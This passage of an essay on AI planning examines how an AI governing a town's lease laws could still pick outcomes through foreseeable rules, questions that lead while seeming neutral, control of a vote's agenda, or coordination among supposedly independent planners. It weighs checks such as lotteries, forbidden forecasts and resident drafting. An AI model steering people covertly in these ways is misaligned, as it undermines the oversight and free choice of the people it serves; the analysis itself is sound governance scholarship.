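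This objection is weak for cars, since a driver can tell whether the engine starts. It is much stronger for friendship, because an event that bores people might still introduce two of them who marry years later. Existing markets also reward somebody's definition of success, often the seller's, so an intermediary could improve on them. It would still be a small planner with an index. Its advantage over the town's AI is that its customers can leave without moving house.

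### An AI that asks questions

Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, worries about AI that steers people by how it presents their choices. For example, someone who would normally choose fish and vegetables might order dinner in a hurry. The app shows him what is most popular nearby, so he orders that, although he wouldn't consider popularity a good reason if he stopped to think. When an AI tailors such nudges to each person, people also lose the shared experience they would need to object together.

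Koralus would have AI work like a good philosophy tutor, who raises the questions a student has overlooked and lets the student answer them. The aim is a judgement that would hold up under the questions that matter to it. Users would own their systems, keep their thoughts private and be able to switch suppliers. The systems would learn which questions matter from communities their users chose to join, so no central authority would set them.

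In the town, such an AI might ask the baker how he would repay the loan on a second oven if the dairy closed, without telling him whether to buy one. But a tutor who could foresee the effect of every question could lead him to either decision while appearing only to ask. Koralus accepts that a manipulator can look like a philosopher, and requires the system itself to seek the truth, though it is hard for a user to check whether it does.

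### When foresight turns rules into outcomes

The same difficulty affects every planner that only sets rules. Hayek had stated it thirty years before his Nobel lecture. *The Road to Serfdom* (Hayek, 1944) compares good laws to signposts, which help travellers without commanding them to take a particular road. Lawmakers can be impartial in this way only because they don't know whom a law will help. If everything were foreseen, he wrote, the state "could hardly do anything and remain impartial". He meant this as an argument against economic planning, but it also applies to an AI that writes nothing except general rules:

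1. For every set of rules it could adopt, the AI foresees what will follow, down to who gets which shop.
2. It has to adopt one set, even if only by keeping the present rules.
3. Anyone who picks an option knowing exactly what each one will bring also picks the result.
4. So the AI chooses the outcome when it chooses the rules, and it cannot leave the outcome open.

Requiring the rules to treat everyone alike would not do much to stop an AI from choosing the outcome. Suppose the lease law has 25 minor details with two options each, such as whether leases start in spring or autumn. That makes about 33.5 million possible laws, while ten shops can occupy ten units in only about 3.6 million ways. If each law led to a random arrangement, the chance that none of them produced the one the AI wanted would be about one in ten thousand. Real laws would not have random effects, but an AI that could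 predict their effects could still control much of the outcome through clauses that don't mention any particular shop.

The second step resembles a claim by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a leading defender of nudges. Sunstein holds that something always influences our choices, so "choice architecture" is inevitable, and he counts even a romantic moon as an example. Koralus replies that we might as well call an untouched rainforest "garden architecture". He adds that a liberal government must distinguish between doing something and failing to prevent it, because it is not allowed to stop many things.

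That distinction also helps with the third step. A teacher who marks an exam fairly may know beforehand who will fail, but she doesn't choose the marking scheme to fail them. The test is whether the AI picks a rule because of its effects on particular people. The town's AI does, since it compares complete forecasts and picks the one with the highest index. The shopkeepers would still make their own decisions, but the AI would have chosen the rules because of what it predicted they would decide.

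### If nobody can foresee the result

The simplest reply is that no real planner has such foresight. Nobody could have known whether the town would come to love music in the back rooms until people had lived with it, and a simulation accurate enough to predict this might have to contain people much like the residents. As long as this is true, an AI that sets rules and waits leaves room for discovery, and the shopkeepers can take justified pride in the street.

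The AI does have to wait to see what a rule does, though. Krier hopes that rules will adjust to people's wishes within seconds, and describes this as governance moving "from statute to thermostat". A thermostat keeps a room at a set temperature without forecasting the weather. Similarly, an AI that changes the lease law every month can push the street toward its target without predicting what will happen there. If it could revise the law only once in ten years, the music would have time to win people over.

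This reply also gives less protection as AI improves, because better forecasts let the AI decide more outcomes when it writes a law, even if it writes one only every ten years. And the AI still has power over the baker each time the law comes up for revision.

### If the council binds the AI to general criteria

The council could limit what the AI may consider when drafting a lease law. It might require the law to apply to everyone, fit on two pages and last ten years, and forbid the AI to use forecasts about identifiable residents. If several drafts met the criteria, the council could draw lots among them. Hayek gives some support for this when he says that being impartial means having no answer to the kind of question we settle by tossing a coin.

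If a lottery chooses among the draft laws that meet set criteria, even an AI with excellent forecasts can't choose the tenants, provided that it can't predict the draw. The criteria must be loose enough for several drafts to pass. A criterion such as "the law that most raises the index" would usually admit only one draft, so the AI would again be choosing the outcome.

Binding the AI would give the baker a lease he could plan around, which is the main benefit of Yudkowsky's stable rules, and he would benefit from his extra effort. Shopkeepers would again largely shape the street, but the town would sometimes end up with a law that the AI could have identified as worse. Inspectors would also need to check that the AI had not used the forbidden forecasts, perhaps by having a separate system that never received them do the drafting. Hayek admitted that even ordinary building regulations have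 some foreseeable effects on particular people, so the council could reduce the AI's favouritism but not eliminate it.

### If residents choose the rules

Residents could also choose the lease law themselves. The experiments on voting suggest this might make them more willing to cooperate, at least when their votes count. They would also depend less on the AI's will, and their descendants could be grateful to people who meant to leave them a good law.

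The AI could still decide the result if it controlled the agenda. Suppose it drafts three laws, A, B and C, and three equally large groups rank them as follows:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopkeepers | A | B | C |
| Homeowners | B | C | A |
| Tenants | C | A | B |

Suppose a town is choosing among three laws, and one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A. If the town votes on two laws and then puts the winner against the remaining one, the law left until last always wins. An AI that wants A and sets the order of the votes can therefore get it passed by putting B against C first, even if it counts every vote honestly.

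Residents would keep more control if they wrote the drafts and set the order of voting themselves, and used AI as Koralus suggests, to ask what they had overlooked. Using several systems from different suppliers would make it harder for any one system to steer the discussion. But taking part in this way requires time that many people won't give. Krier would let personal agents deliberate and vote continually on their owners' behalf. This would save time, but the students who cooperated more under a rule they had chosen had cast their own votes, so the effect may not carry over to rules chosen by agents.

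Self-government would preserve freedom and the pride of having made something together. It would do less to protect slang and other things that develop without anyone deciding on them, unless residents also voted to leave those alone.

### If several planners coexist

With several independent planners, none sets all the rules, and they cannot all have perfect foresight. For example, two neighbouring towns might each hold a market on either Friday or Saturday, with one town's AI wanting different days and the other's wanting the same day. If each AI could predict the other's final choice and respond to it, the markets would have to be on different days and on the same day, which is impossible. At least one AI must therefore sometimes be wrong. This shows only that rivalry limits foresight, and two AIs with compatible goals could still predict each other very well.

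Separate planners keep some of the benefits of discovery and give the baker somewhere to go, unless the towns use the same model or their AIs agree on a common plan. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that AI agents may be easier to coordinate than people, which would help in a crisis but could make ten planners act as one. A single planner could also have many parts. An abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Séb Krier, continued* (2025) argues that general AI may first appear as a group of cooperating agents with different skills. If such a group gave the baker a single order to move, its having many members would make no difference to him.

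Competition between rival planners may also erode what people value, so the towns need some shared rules. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* recommends spreading power widely but avoiding highly fragmented government. It argues that when many people share power, they gain more from jointly funding what they all care about. Suppose saving a forest costs 10 and is worth 3 to each of ten towns. No town will pay for it alone, but a tax of 1 on each would leave every town better off by 2. A common authority could collect that tax without planning any town's market street.

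How much each town keeps would still depend on its own planner. If all ten AIs moved bakers every month, the baker could choose which AI to live under, but he could not stay anywhere long enough to earn the reputation he had before. For him to regain it, at least one town would have to let its shopkeepers stay where they are, and the others would have to let people move there.
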